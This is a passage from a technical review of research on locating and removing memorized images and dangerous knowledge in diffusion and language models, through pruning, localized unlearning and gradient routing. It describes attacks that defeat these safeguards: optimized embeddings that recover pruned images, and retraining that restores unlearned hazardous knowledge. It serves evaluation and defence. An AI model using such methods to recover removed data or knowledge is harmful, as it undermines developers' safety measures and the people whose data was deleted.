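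The encoder processes the prompt from left to right, so the end-of-text vector summarizes the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the unused positions with the same end-of-text token, which produces dozens of near-copies of that summary. A researcher who blanked only the original would conclude that it contributes nothing, as in the toy model where either of two components is enough. Blanking all the padding often damages the image, but using exclamation marks as padding lowered the similarity to 0.14 without hurting quality.

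### NeMo and the value neurons

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of memorization in the U-Net's cross-attention, where the prompt enters. They focused on the value layers, which compute what each text vector passes on to the image. Setting a value neuron to zero blocks part of the prompt's signal.

Their method, NeMo, needs a quick test for copying. It runs only the first denoising step from ten different noise samples. If the model is about to copy a picture, the ten predicted changes look alike. The search then has three stages:

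1. Measure how far each neuron's activation on the memorized prompt is from its average on ordinary prompts, in standard deviations. A neuron that averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and reaches 0.9 on this prompt, scores 7.
2. Switch off every neuron that scores above 5. If the first steps still look too similar, lower the cutoff by 0.25, add the most active neurons in each layer, and repeat.
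3. Switch the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and keep off only those whose return brings the similarity back.

Hintersdorf and colleagues tested NeMo on 500 prompts known to cause copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They called a prompt "verbatim" if at least one of ten generated images scored above 0.7 for similarity to the training picture, and "template" otherwise. Template copies repeat only part of a picture, such as a phone case that reappears with different patterns.

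NeMo selected a median of four neurons for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. For 28 verbatim prompts it selected just one. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the median similarity of verbatim copies from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off equally many random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed, even with 750 neurons switched off. NeMo selected no neurons for 442 of 500 prompts that don't cause copying. These results are good evidence that the selected neurons contribute to copying when the model receives prompts that cause it.

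The pruning result is weaker evidence that the neurons store the pictures. Two neurons in the first value layer accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. One was linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, so neither was specific to a single picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. But they also called single neurons "responsible for memorizing particular training samples", which sounds like a claim about storage. For a few prompts, mostly template ones, the method selected more than 100 neurons, and switching them off didn't stop the copying.

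### Wanda and the feed-forward weights

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, looked in a different place, the second matrix of the U-Net's feed-forward layers (its MLPs). They adapted Wanda, a method for pruning language models, which scores each weight by its size and the strength of its input:

*score = |weight| × size of its input across the memorized prompts*

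A weight's score is its absolute value times the size of its input, so a weight of −0.5 whose input has size 4 scores 2. The method finds the 1% of weights with the highest scores in each row of the matrix and sets to zero those that score higher than they do on an empty prompt. NeMo selects neurons for one prompt at a time, but a single round of this pruning is meant to work for all memorized pictures.

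Chavhan and colleagues selected weights using ten random sets of ten memorized prompts, and found largely the same weights each time. Pruning the weights found with any one set also reduced copying on prompts outside that set, which is their best evidence for a shared location. The overlap is weaker evidence because they compared memorized prompts with an empty prompt rather than with ordinary ones, so some of the shared weights may matter for prompts in general.

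To test pruning on newly memorized images, they also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on data in which 100 pictures appeared 50 times each. An attack that generates many images per prompt and looks for near-duplicates recovered eight of the pictures before pruning and none afterwards.

### Searching for another way in

All these tests gave the pruned model text prompts. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, searched for other inputs that bring the pictures back. Their method, DoRI, leaves the pruned weights alone and adjusts the vectors that the text encoder would normally supply, known together as the text embedding. At each step, it adds noise to the memorized picture, has the model predict that noise, and changes the embedding to reduce the error:

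*new embedding = old embedding − learning rate × gradient of ‖true noise − predicted noise‖²*

Every step uses fresh noise and a random noise level, so that the final embedding works from any starting noise. Kowalczuk and colleagues started from the original prompt's embedding and allowed 50 steps. The table shows how many verbatim pictures the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts. There were 112 such pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 32 for version 2.0.

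| Model | Original prompt | Optimized embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, unpruned | 98% | – |
| Version 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Version 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Version 2.0, unpruned | 100% | – |
| Version 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Version 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

After NeMo, a single step of optimization was enough to bring back 73% of the pictures in version 1.4.

Like the fitted word vectors in the concept-erasure tests, the optimized embedding might itself contain the picture. It has 59,136 numbers, more than enough to hold the 16,384 in the compressed image. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 steps on 100 pictures that the model had not memorized, it found embeddings that reproduced all of them.

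The limit of 50 steps is therefore essential to the experiment. At that limit, the search reproduced at most 2% of non-memorized pictures (the paper reports both 0.00 and 0.02). The figure rose to 8% at 100 steps and 25% at 150. The search needed up to about 200 steps even for pictures that the model itself had generated from ordinary captions. This control makes the result much more convincing than those of the concept-erasure tests, which had no comparable control. The control is imperfect because it used the unpruned model and different pictures, and a podcast cover may be easier to reproduce than a photograph.

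The search reproduced template copies less often. Based on the foreground alone, it reproduced 35% of them after pruning with NeMo and 24% after pruning with Wanda, compared with 7% of non-memorized images.

### Three tests of locality

Kowalczuk and colleagues concluded that the model doesn't store a memorized picture in a small set of weights. They gave three more pieces of evidence, mostly from 100 optimized embeddings for one memorized picture.

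To see whether the triggers lie close together, they started the searches from 100 random points. Every search produced the picture, and the final embeddings were even more spread out than the starting points. They got the same result when they started from the embeddings of 100 unrelated prompts. This shows that blocking inputs near the original caption won't stop the model from producing the picture, but it is weak evidence about whether the memory is localized in the weights, because embeddings that are far apart can activate the same neuron. For example, a neuron that responds only to the first number in an embedding is activated equally by (5, 0, 9) and (5, −8, 1).

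The team then compared the model's activations across the 100 embeddings, using the same starting noise. In the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune, the activations differed on average about as much as they did across prompts for 100 different memorized pictures, though slightly less in Wanda's layers. The team made this comparison only at the first denoising step. One step is enough for NeMo's value layers, because their activations depend only on the text embedding and stay the same throughout generation. For the same reason, though, the comparison in those layers largely repeats the finding that the embeddings differ. The activations in Wanda's feed-forward layers also depend on the image, so they could become more alike as the picture takes shape.

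Two sets of activations can also be far apart on average and still have a few values in common. If two sets of 1,000 activations match on five neurons and differ on the other 995, the distance between them will be large, even if those five neurons produce the image.

A more direct test is to compare the weights that each method selected for different embeddings. The team measured the overlap for each pair of embeddings in the same way as Lei and Yao did for sparse features. Wanda's overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but the high values are partly an artifact because NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, which the team counted as perfect agreement.

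An overlap of 0.6 means that two sets of 100 weights share 75, whereas two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of only about 0.005. More tellingly, the weights selected for different embeddings of the same picture overlapped about as much as those selected for prompts for different pictures. The methods seem to select a common group of weights plus others that vary with the input, and neither group is specific to the picture. Chavhan and colleagues also reported a common group, but the search still brought most pictures back after that group was pruned.

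Repeated pruning provides stronger evidence against the location NeMo identifies than any of these comparisons. Kowalczuk and colleagues pruned the selected neurons, optimized new embeddings to reproduce the pictures, pruned the neurons those embeddings used, and continued for five rounds. By the end, the original prompts reproduced none of the pictures, but the optimized embeddings reproduced 99% of them. In some cases NeMo found no more neurons to prune, yet the embeddings still reproduced the picture.

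The value neurons therefore look like one route from the text to the picture, as Hintersdorf and colleagues' remark about triggers suggests. But the experiments don't establish that the picture is spread throughout the model, which is how Kowalczuk and colleagues describe it. It could be in a fairly compact set of weights that neither method examined, such as those in the convolutional layers. Hintersdorf and colleagues randomly switched off half the neurons in individual convolutional layers without stopping the copying, but the picture could still be stored there if several layers can each supply it.

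### Retraining the whole U-Net

If a picture has many triggers, one remedy is to train the model against many of them. Kowalczuk and colleagues did this with adversarial fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights in the U-Net:

1. Use a NeMo-pruned model to make surrogate images, which resemble the memorized picture in content and style without copying it.
2. Search for an embedding that triggers the picture, starting from its caption in one pass through the pictures and from random noise in the next.
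3. Train the model to produce the surrogates from that embedding, and mix in ordinary images and captions to preserve its other abilities.

After five passes, the 50-step search reproduced only 2% of the pictures. Image quality improved on FID, from 14.4 to 13.6 (lower is better), but other measures were less favourable. When a model of human preferences ranked five versions of the generator, the pruned version's average rank was 3.19, compared with 2.61 before pruning. A short round of extra training on ordinary images improved the rank to 2.74 and left 3% of the pictures reproducible.

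A longer search, with 100 steps from random starting points, was more successful and brought back 29% of the pictures, so the ordinary version of the training had not removed everything. When training also used 100-step searches, the figure fell to 5%. This is close to the 8% for non-memorized pictures at 100 steps, although those searches started from the pictures' captions.

Pruning more of the feed-forward weights with Wanda also removes the pictures, but at a high cost:

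| Change to version 1.4 | Reproduced by the 50-step search | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Prune 2% of the weights | 54% | 18.2 |
| Prune 3% | 32% | 20.4 |
| Prune 5% | 8% | 25.5 |
| Prune 10% | 1% | 37.3 |
| Fine-tune the whole U-Net | 2% | 13.6 |

The damage is worst for related images. When the team prompted the model with paraphrases of the memorized captions, the FID between its images and the unedited model's was 80.7 after 10% pruning and 49.2 after fine-tuning. At this level of pruning, the model may be failing to reproduce the memorized images partly because it has become worse at generating anything similar.

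Kowalczuk and colleagues take the success of fine-tuning as support for their view that memorization is not local. However, besides changing more weights than pruning does, their method trains against many triggers and gives the model surrogate images to draw instead. When they left out the surrogates and trained only on ordinary images, the search still reproduced 98% of the memorized images after five passes, so changing all the weights isn't enough by itself.

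They also tried LoRA, which adds a small trainable change to each chosen weight matrix, and it failed even after 50 passes. This failure doesn't show that the change has to be widespread, because LoRA restricts how complex the change to each matrix can be, and they applied it to layers throughout the U-Net. A better test would run the full adversarial training on one type of layer at a time.

### Older models and typed prompts

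Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, because it is the only model with a large public set of known memorized prompts. Kim and No found that some of the 500 prompts in that set cause copying only with particular starting noise, and that others match a training picture other than the intended one. Later models copy less, at least partly because their developers removed duplicates from the training data. According to Kim and No, researchers had not systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization as of May 2026.

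Newer research covers a wider range of models but often addresses a different question. *JaRS* (2026), for example, tests several versions of Stable Diffusion and a diffusion transformer, but it locates the copied region within an image, such as a watermark or a foreground product, rather than the weights that produce it.

It is also unclear whether a typed prompt could recover the hidden images. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would recover them after pruning, and it found none. Their optimized embeddings also have no clear relation to those of real prompts. A better search might still succeed, but pruning may be adequate protection for a company that accepts only typed prompts and keeps its weights private.

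Anyone with a copy of the weights can supply an embedding directly. But to find one with DoRI, they must already have the picture, because the search compares the model's predictions with it. The method is therefore more useful for checking whether a model can reproduce a known picture than for stealing pictures from it. For example, someone who has asked a developer to delete a photograph could use it to test the released model.

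## Removing dangerous knowledge from selected parts of a language model

In localized unlearning, developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model by changing only a selected part of its weights. Checking whether the knowledge is gone is hard because the model could use it to answer many different questions, in many wordings and languages.

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons for changing only a small, well-chosen fraction of the weights. Doing so should damage other abilities less than changing all the weights, and take less computation. If those weights store the knowledge, its removal should also last, because nothing would be left for a new prompt or further training to recover. Ideally, the unlearned model would behave like one retrained from scratch without the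 unwanted data. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues worked with image classifiers and found that a fixed choice of weights, such as always changing the deepest layers, either removed the unwanted examples or preserved accuracy, but not both.

The main experiments on language models also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge: athletes' sports, invented authors, invented people's contact details and school chemistry. Researchers can score such facts easily and publish them safely. But these are mostly short, separate facts, while making a weapon involves many connected steps, so a method that removes the stand-ins may not remove dangerous knowledge.

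### Looking up a fact and expressing it

When a model completes "LeBron James plays the sport of", early MLPs add his sport to the vector at his name, and later heads and MLPs turn it into the word "basketball". *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared editing the first stage, fact lookup, with editing the components that most affect the output. The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and two sets of harmless facts, the sports of 1,567 athletes and CounterFact.

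To find the lookup stage for facts about athletes, the researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations. Accuracy rose steeply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes, so for those facts they used path patching to find the components that directly affect the answer's logit, and then the MLPs that affect the logit through those components.

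The researchers used causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation, to select the components that most affect the output. Each selection contained the same number of parameters. They then trained only the selected weights, with terms in the loss to preserve other facts and ordinary text prediction.

In one task, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often it still gave the right sport, first in the sentence format used for training and then in a multiple-choice format. The last two columns show its accuracy on other athletes and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

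| Weights trained | Sentence | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching appeared to work perfectly in the sentence format, but in the multiple-choice format the model still chose the right sport more than three quarters of the time. Training the whole model worked far better than either tracing method and nearly as well as training the lookup stage, though it lowered the model's MMLU score by almost two points.

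The differences among the best scores mean little. Each question offered four sports, so a model that had forgotten everything would be right about 25% of the time. Because every athlete in the forgotten group played basketball, a model can score below 25% just by avoiding the answer "basketball".

Another task avoids this problem. The researchers chose 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the model to name a wrong sport for each one. In the multiple-choice format, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else. On CounterFact, lookup edits also transferred best to multiple choice and changed fewer similar facts by mistake. They transferred best to paraphrases too, except when the researchers made the edits in four batches, in which case editing a random selection of components worked better.

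### Why the stage matters

A model needs the same fact to complete a sentence about an athlete's sport as to answer a multiple-choice question about it, but it expresses that fact differently. If training disables only the components that produce the word "basketball", other components can still read the sport from the vector at the athlete's name and pick the right option. If the early MLPs no longer write the sport to that vector, later components have no sport to read there in either format.

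Guo and colleagues tested whether edited models still represented an athlete's original sport, using probes trained on athletes whose facts they had not edited. After edits chosen by tracing, the probes could still read the original sport in the early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. After lookup edits, the probes detected the original sport least often and the false one in the earliest layers. The lookup edits had therefore changed the information inside the model as well as its answer, though they replaced the original sport with a false one rather than deleting it.

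The explanation fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the later MLPs, which express facts, and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% of the parameters in the later MLPs and 36% in the lookup MLPs. When the researchers instead learned which weights to switch off, about 6 million in all, the causal tracing version switched off 0.15% of the weights in the later MLPs and 0.13% in the lookup MLPs. So causal tracing did not clearly favour the later stage. Its edits may have failed because they left enough of the lookup stage unchanged to supply the fact.

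Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact hardly helps in choosing which layer to edit. The new results are consistent with this, but they suggest that a location found by another method can help, at least when the test is whether an edit still works in a new format.

To test whether the loss would last, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport is almost no help in predicting another's, so correct answers on the second half should come mostly from knowledge that survived the edit. The models recovered up to 63% of these answers after edits chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, which suggests that the models with lookup edits were still giving many of the false answers they had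 learned.

However, this test doesn't single out the lookup stage, because models edited throughout the network, in all MLPs, or in random components resisted relearning nearly as well. The other tasks don't help compare the edits. Every model that had forgotten the basketball players relearned them completely, because half of the list is enough to teach a model that the answer is always basketball. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7%.

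### The right weights against random weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked whether finding the right weights helps unlearning at all. In place of dangerous knowledge, they used TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, and tried to make the model forget a tenth of them. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, and selected from the vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream.

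A model usually loses more general ability the further unlearning goes, so comparing methods at one arbitrary point can favour the wrong one. Lee and colleagues therefore followed each method throughout training. They measured memory by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. They plotted forgetting against retention and took the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

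Three existing localization methods each picked 10% of the vectors. In Llama, their areas were between 0.491 and 0.525, compared with 0.529 for vectors picked at random. In OLMo2 they were between 0.508 and 0.542, compared with 0.582. The methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones:

1. Train a model on the authors it should remember. This model has never seen the others, so it is the ideal result of unlearning.
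2. Choose 10% of the vectors at random and train only those on the authors to be forgotten.
3. Unlearn these authors by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Knowing the right vectors made no detectable difference. Across 16 comparisons, covering four unlearning algorithms, two models and two measures, the smallest p-value was 0.31. For one algorithm in Llama, the area was 0.619 with the right vectors and 0.625 with the wrong ones. With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but probably not a large one.

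Lee and colleagues also tried training the model to match the ideal model's MLP outputs layer by layer, because the usual algorithms might give too little guidance about what to change. The wrong vectors could again reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones. The researchers conclude that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to work.

This is convincing evidence about what the model outputs, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. When the researchers changed only the wrong vectors, the vectors that had learned about the authors stayed the same. Changes to other weights must have offset their effect, much as an edit at one layer can override a fact that other layers supply. Undoing those changes would restore the original knowledge. The measures of forgetting and retention can't distinguish offsetting from erasure, so the experiment leaves open whether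 changing the right vectors would make the loss last longer.

The result also seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' table, where training random components hardly removed anything. Part of the reason may be that Guo and colleagues reused the learning rate for causal tracing instead of searching for a good one for the random selection. Another difference is that Gemma and Llama learned about athletes in ordinary training, which can change any weight, while Lee and colleagues confined the knowledge about authors to a tenth of the vectors.

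### Personal data planted in known weights

Boglioni, Thibault Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which one can directly check where an unlearning method makes its changes. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They used gradient routing so that text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. When each group got only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorize enough to be useful.

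The model was meant to forget three groups and retain the other three. For each kind of detail, such as email addresses or phone numbers, the test used 100 people whose details the model had memorized from the groups to forget, and another 100 from the groups to retain.

The researchers scored how well each method targeted the right weights by the probability that a weight holding data to be forgotten shows more sign of targeted change than a weight that doesn't. A score of 0.5 means the targeting is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. They measured change in several ways and used each method's best score. For comparison, they ran an "oracle", a simple algorithm that was given the right weights and could change only those.

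The table shows the results for email addresses. The memory columns give the share of an address's tokens that the model still predicted correctly after unlearning.

| Method | Memory, 1B model | Memory, 7B model | MMLU change, 7B (points) | Aim, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
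| Oracle | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

AlphaEdit and MemFlex change selected parts of the network, while SimNPO can change any weight. None of the three scored above 0.52 in any test. In the 7B model, MemFlex matched the oracle on both memory and MMLU although it showed no ability to target the right parts of the network, so we can't tell from good results on those measures where a method made its changes.

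A low aim score is limited evidence against a method, because Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's data over individual weights at random, and a method that chooses whole components can't reproduce that pattern. When they checked AlphaEdit and MemFlex only within the components each can change, they found no better aim. But ordinary training may leave knowledge in a more recognizable pattern, which these methods might find more easily.

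Next, they trained the unlearned models on the details of other invented people. They asked for each forgotten detail 200 times and counted how many people's details the model gave at least once. Many email addresses returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after the oracle. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because an email address is often based on its owner's name.

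The link between targeting and lasting removal was weaker for other details. For phone numbers and driver's licences, removal by SimNPO held up under the further training as well as removal by the oracle. With MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. So an untargeted change can sometimes last, at least against a fairly simple attack.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that even a simple method is effective when it targets the right weights. But their comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of targeting from that of the algorithm, because the oracle used a different algorithm from the other three methods. Lee and colleagues held the algorithm constant and found no benefit from accurate targeting, but their measures could not show whether the loss of knowledge would last. An experiment would settle the disagreement if it ran one algorithm on the right weights and on an equal number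 of wrong ones, then retrained both models and measured how much knowledge returned.

### Edits at different depths across languages

Knowledge removed in one language can remain available in another. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, used high-school chemistry questions as a harmless substitute for hazardous chemistry. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the questions in seven languages, until it answered 86% correctly in English and 64% in Hindi. When they changed all layers to make it unlearn the English questions, its English score fell to 28%, but it still answered 43% to 55% of the questions correctly in the other languages. Unlearning the Hindi questions lowered the Hindi score to 2% and did not change the scores in the other languages.

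They then made the model unlearn the questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, changing one layer at a time. The algorithm, RMU, pushes the layer's vectors for unwanted text towards a fixed random vector and is designed to leave its vectors for other text in place. The next table gives the average chemistry score over all seven languages, and the scores on history and law questions, which the unlearning should not have lowered. The unlearning did not use German or Italian.

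| Layer changed | Chemistry, average | History and law, English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 84% | 58% | 62% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 1% | 75% | 35% | 37% |
| 9 | 1% | 77% | 49% | 61% |
| 16 | 0% | 79% | 56% | 59% |
| 30 | 74% | 84% | 58% | 62% |

A change at layer 2 removed the chemistry answers but also destroyed most of what the model could do in German and Italian. A change at layer 30, near the output, removed almost nothing, even in English. Li and colleagues' explanation is that in multilingual models, early layers handle features of the particular language, middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, and late layers turn the result back into one language. By layer 30, the model has already retrieved the chemistry. The middle layers are therefore where a change made in three languages can affect all seven.

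Deep changes also failed with two other unlearning algorithms, which makes their failure the more reliable part of this result. The damage from shallow changes depended on the algorithm. With SimNPO, a shallow change lowered the average chemistry score to 0.7% but left the history and law average at 55.3%, close to the original 59.1%.

The rule for choosing a layer is also less reliable than the Llama results suggest. It selects layers where translations of the same question have similar vectors and where vectors do not cluster by language. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it selected layer 19, where unlearning left an average chemistry score of 15.8%. Unlearning at layer 12, which the rule excluded, reduced that score to 1.6%, while the history and law average was only slightly lower than at layer 19 (11.7% compared with 13.3%).

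Scores near zero may also reflect a failure to answer in the expected form rather than a lack of knowledge. The questions have four options, so a model that knew no chemistry but answered every question should score about 25%. Before any training on these questions, Llama scored only 12% in English, which suggests that it often failed in this way. The unlearned model may have the same problem.

Li and colleagues tried to rule this out with the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token probabilities. The probability of the right answer in English was 23.0% in the original model, 29.4% after the extra training, and 1.5% after the change at layer 9. The change therefore did much more than undo what the model had learned from the questions, and it seems to have disrupted the processing of chemistry questions in general. They also evaluated the model on the same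 questions they had used for unlearning, though some were in new languages, so it is unclear whether other chemistry knowledge survived. Neither check tests whether further training would bring the answers back.

### Knowledge that returns after further training

Relearning is a useful test because a model that has only stopped using some knowledge should recover it faster than a model that never had it. Retraining a model on the removed facts and then testing it on the same facts proves little, since any capable model can learn them. Researchers get better evidence by retraining on some of the facts and testing the model on the rest, as Guo and colleagues did, or by retraining on unrelated material. Both can restore much of the supposedly removed knowledge, and have done so with several unlearning methods, including on exam questions about hazardous biology.

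When a model's score rises with further training after unlearning, recovered knowledge may account for only part of the rise. Suppose a model scored 70% before unlearning, 30% after it and 50% after further training. If the same training also lifts a model that never learned the material from 30% to 45%, only 5 of the 20 points are evidence that some of the knowledge survived unlearning. Further training can also repair general damage from unlearning, such as a lost ability to follow the question format, and this raises scores in every subject.

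Another reason multiple-choice scores overstate recovery is that a model can choose the right option and then give an explanation that contradicts it or is incoherent. Researchers read recovered models' explanations on the biology questions and found that fewer than half of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. The unlearning itself caused some of this incoherence, since answers that had been right all along often had poor explanations too. The scores can also understate recovery, because a model can fail a multiple-choice test and still reveal useful information in free text.

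### Tests for a claim of removal

No set of tests can prove that knowledge is gone, because each test covers only the routes to it that someone thought of. But a developer who claims to have removed dangerous knowledge should at least be able to pass these:

1. Ask for the knowledge in formats, wordings and languages that played no part in the unlearning, and include new questions on the same subject. Many of the edits that looked perfect in Guo and colleagues' sentence format would fail here.
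2. Compare the model with one that never learned the material. The two should score about the same. A much lower score suggests that the model is avoiding answers or can no longer process the questions.
3. Retrain both models, once on unrelated material and once on part of the removed knowledge, and test them on the remainder. The unlearned model should not improve faster than the other. Someone should also read its written answers.
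4. Measure what else the model has lost, including in related subjects and in languages that the unlearning left out.

A developer who also claims that the choice of weights mattered needs to apply the same algorithm to an equally large random selection of weights, tuned with equal care. The developer should then run all four tests on both models, because a difference may appear only after retraining.

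The measures also need testing. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) provides more than 450 models for which researchers know whether the knowledge is present, so they can check whether a measure's result is correct. For real dangerous knowledge, the comparison model in the second and third tests is the hardest part to obtain, because a developer would have to find all the text that teaches the subject and train another model without it.

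## Training a model to keep a capability in one place

Developers can choose before training where a model will store dangerous knowledge, instead of searching the finished model for it and working with whatever arrangement training produced. They let text on the dangerous subject change only certain weights, then delete those weights after training. This works only if the rest of the network hasn't learned the subject too.

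### Gradient routing

In each training step, the model first predicts the next token. The error then travels back through the layers and gives every weight a gradient, a number that indicates how changing that weight would change the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply some of the gradients by a mask, usually 1 or 0, which depends on the text. In the simplest case,

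*new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient*

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 2, the weight falls by 0.2 if the mask is 1 and stays the same if the mask is 0. The mask doesn't change the prediction, so a weight can help to predict a virology paper without being changed by training on it.

To remove a capability from a language model, Cloud and colleagues proceed as follows:

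1. Label the training text that teaches the capability.
2. Add extra neurons to some layers.
3. Train the model from scratch. On chosen words in the labelled text, let the extra neurons learn normally, and slow, block or even reverse learning in the original parts of those layers.
4. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to make it bad at predicting the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When every such story had a label, data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled text, worked best. After a correction for general damage to the model, gradient routing resisted retraining only about as well as RMU, the unlearning algorithm from the multilingual chemistry experiment. But when some labels were missing, gradient routing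 beat filtering, even after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

Missing labels hurt filtering because the new model learns normally from every story the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues suggest that gradient routing partly avoids this through absorption. Once the extra neurons can handle forest stories, they also help predict the unlabelled forest stories. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about forests. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words they had not routed.

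### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject, and treats text in three ways:

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Active | Reserved weights only |
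| Labelled as wanted | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

Setting the reserved weights to zero on wanted text prepares the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

The earlier method masks the gradients of activations, the values that pass between parts of the network, in a few layers. This blocks the error signal as it travels backward, so it also changes what earlier weights learn. Some other weights, including the matrix that produces the MLP's output, still learn from the unwanted text. SGTM calculates all the gradients and then discards those for weights outside the reserved part. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods on Wikipedia, the model trained with the earlier method had about the same losses at the end of training as a filtered model had a fifth of the way through.

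Their first test used a 64-million-parameter model and 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. Filtering removed much less Spanish when even a small share of the Spanish stories lacked labels. SGTM's results worsened more slowly as that share grew. With 1% unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. The SGTM model's English was slightly worse, at about the level the model trained with the 99% filter reached 80% of the way through training.

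### Biology in Wikipedia

In the second test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. A weak filter discarded only articles classified as biology, and a strict filter also discarded medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed the results as compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same prediction loss with 38% less training compute. The last column shows how many steps of further training, half of it on biology, each model needed to match an ordinary model on biology.

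| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general subjects because they trained on more general text with the same compute. SGTM's main drawback is its 5% penalty (6% elsewhere in the paper), but it removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did much less damage to related subjects.

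A model unlearned with RMU relearned biology in 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens, compared with 92 million for SGTM. A generally weaker model might relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss roughly matched SGTM's. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at the start. They acknowledge that some of the biology was therefore probably easy to recover.

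The model had also learned little biology before the deletion, when its compute penalty on the subject was already 85%. SGTM had prevented much of the learning as well as confining it. This matters only if the developer wants to offer a full version to trusted users, rather than just remove biology. When the researchers enlarged the reserved part and let biology text update some shared weights, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. That model came much closer to learning biology in one place, though more of what it learned survived the deletion.

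### Leakage into the other weights

To measure how much unlabelled Spanish the other weights had absorbed, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish. They then found the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the SGTM model after deletion:

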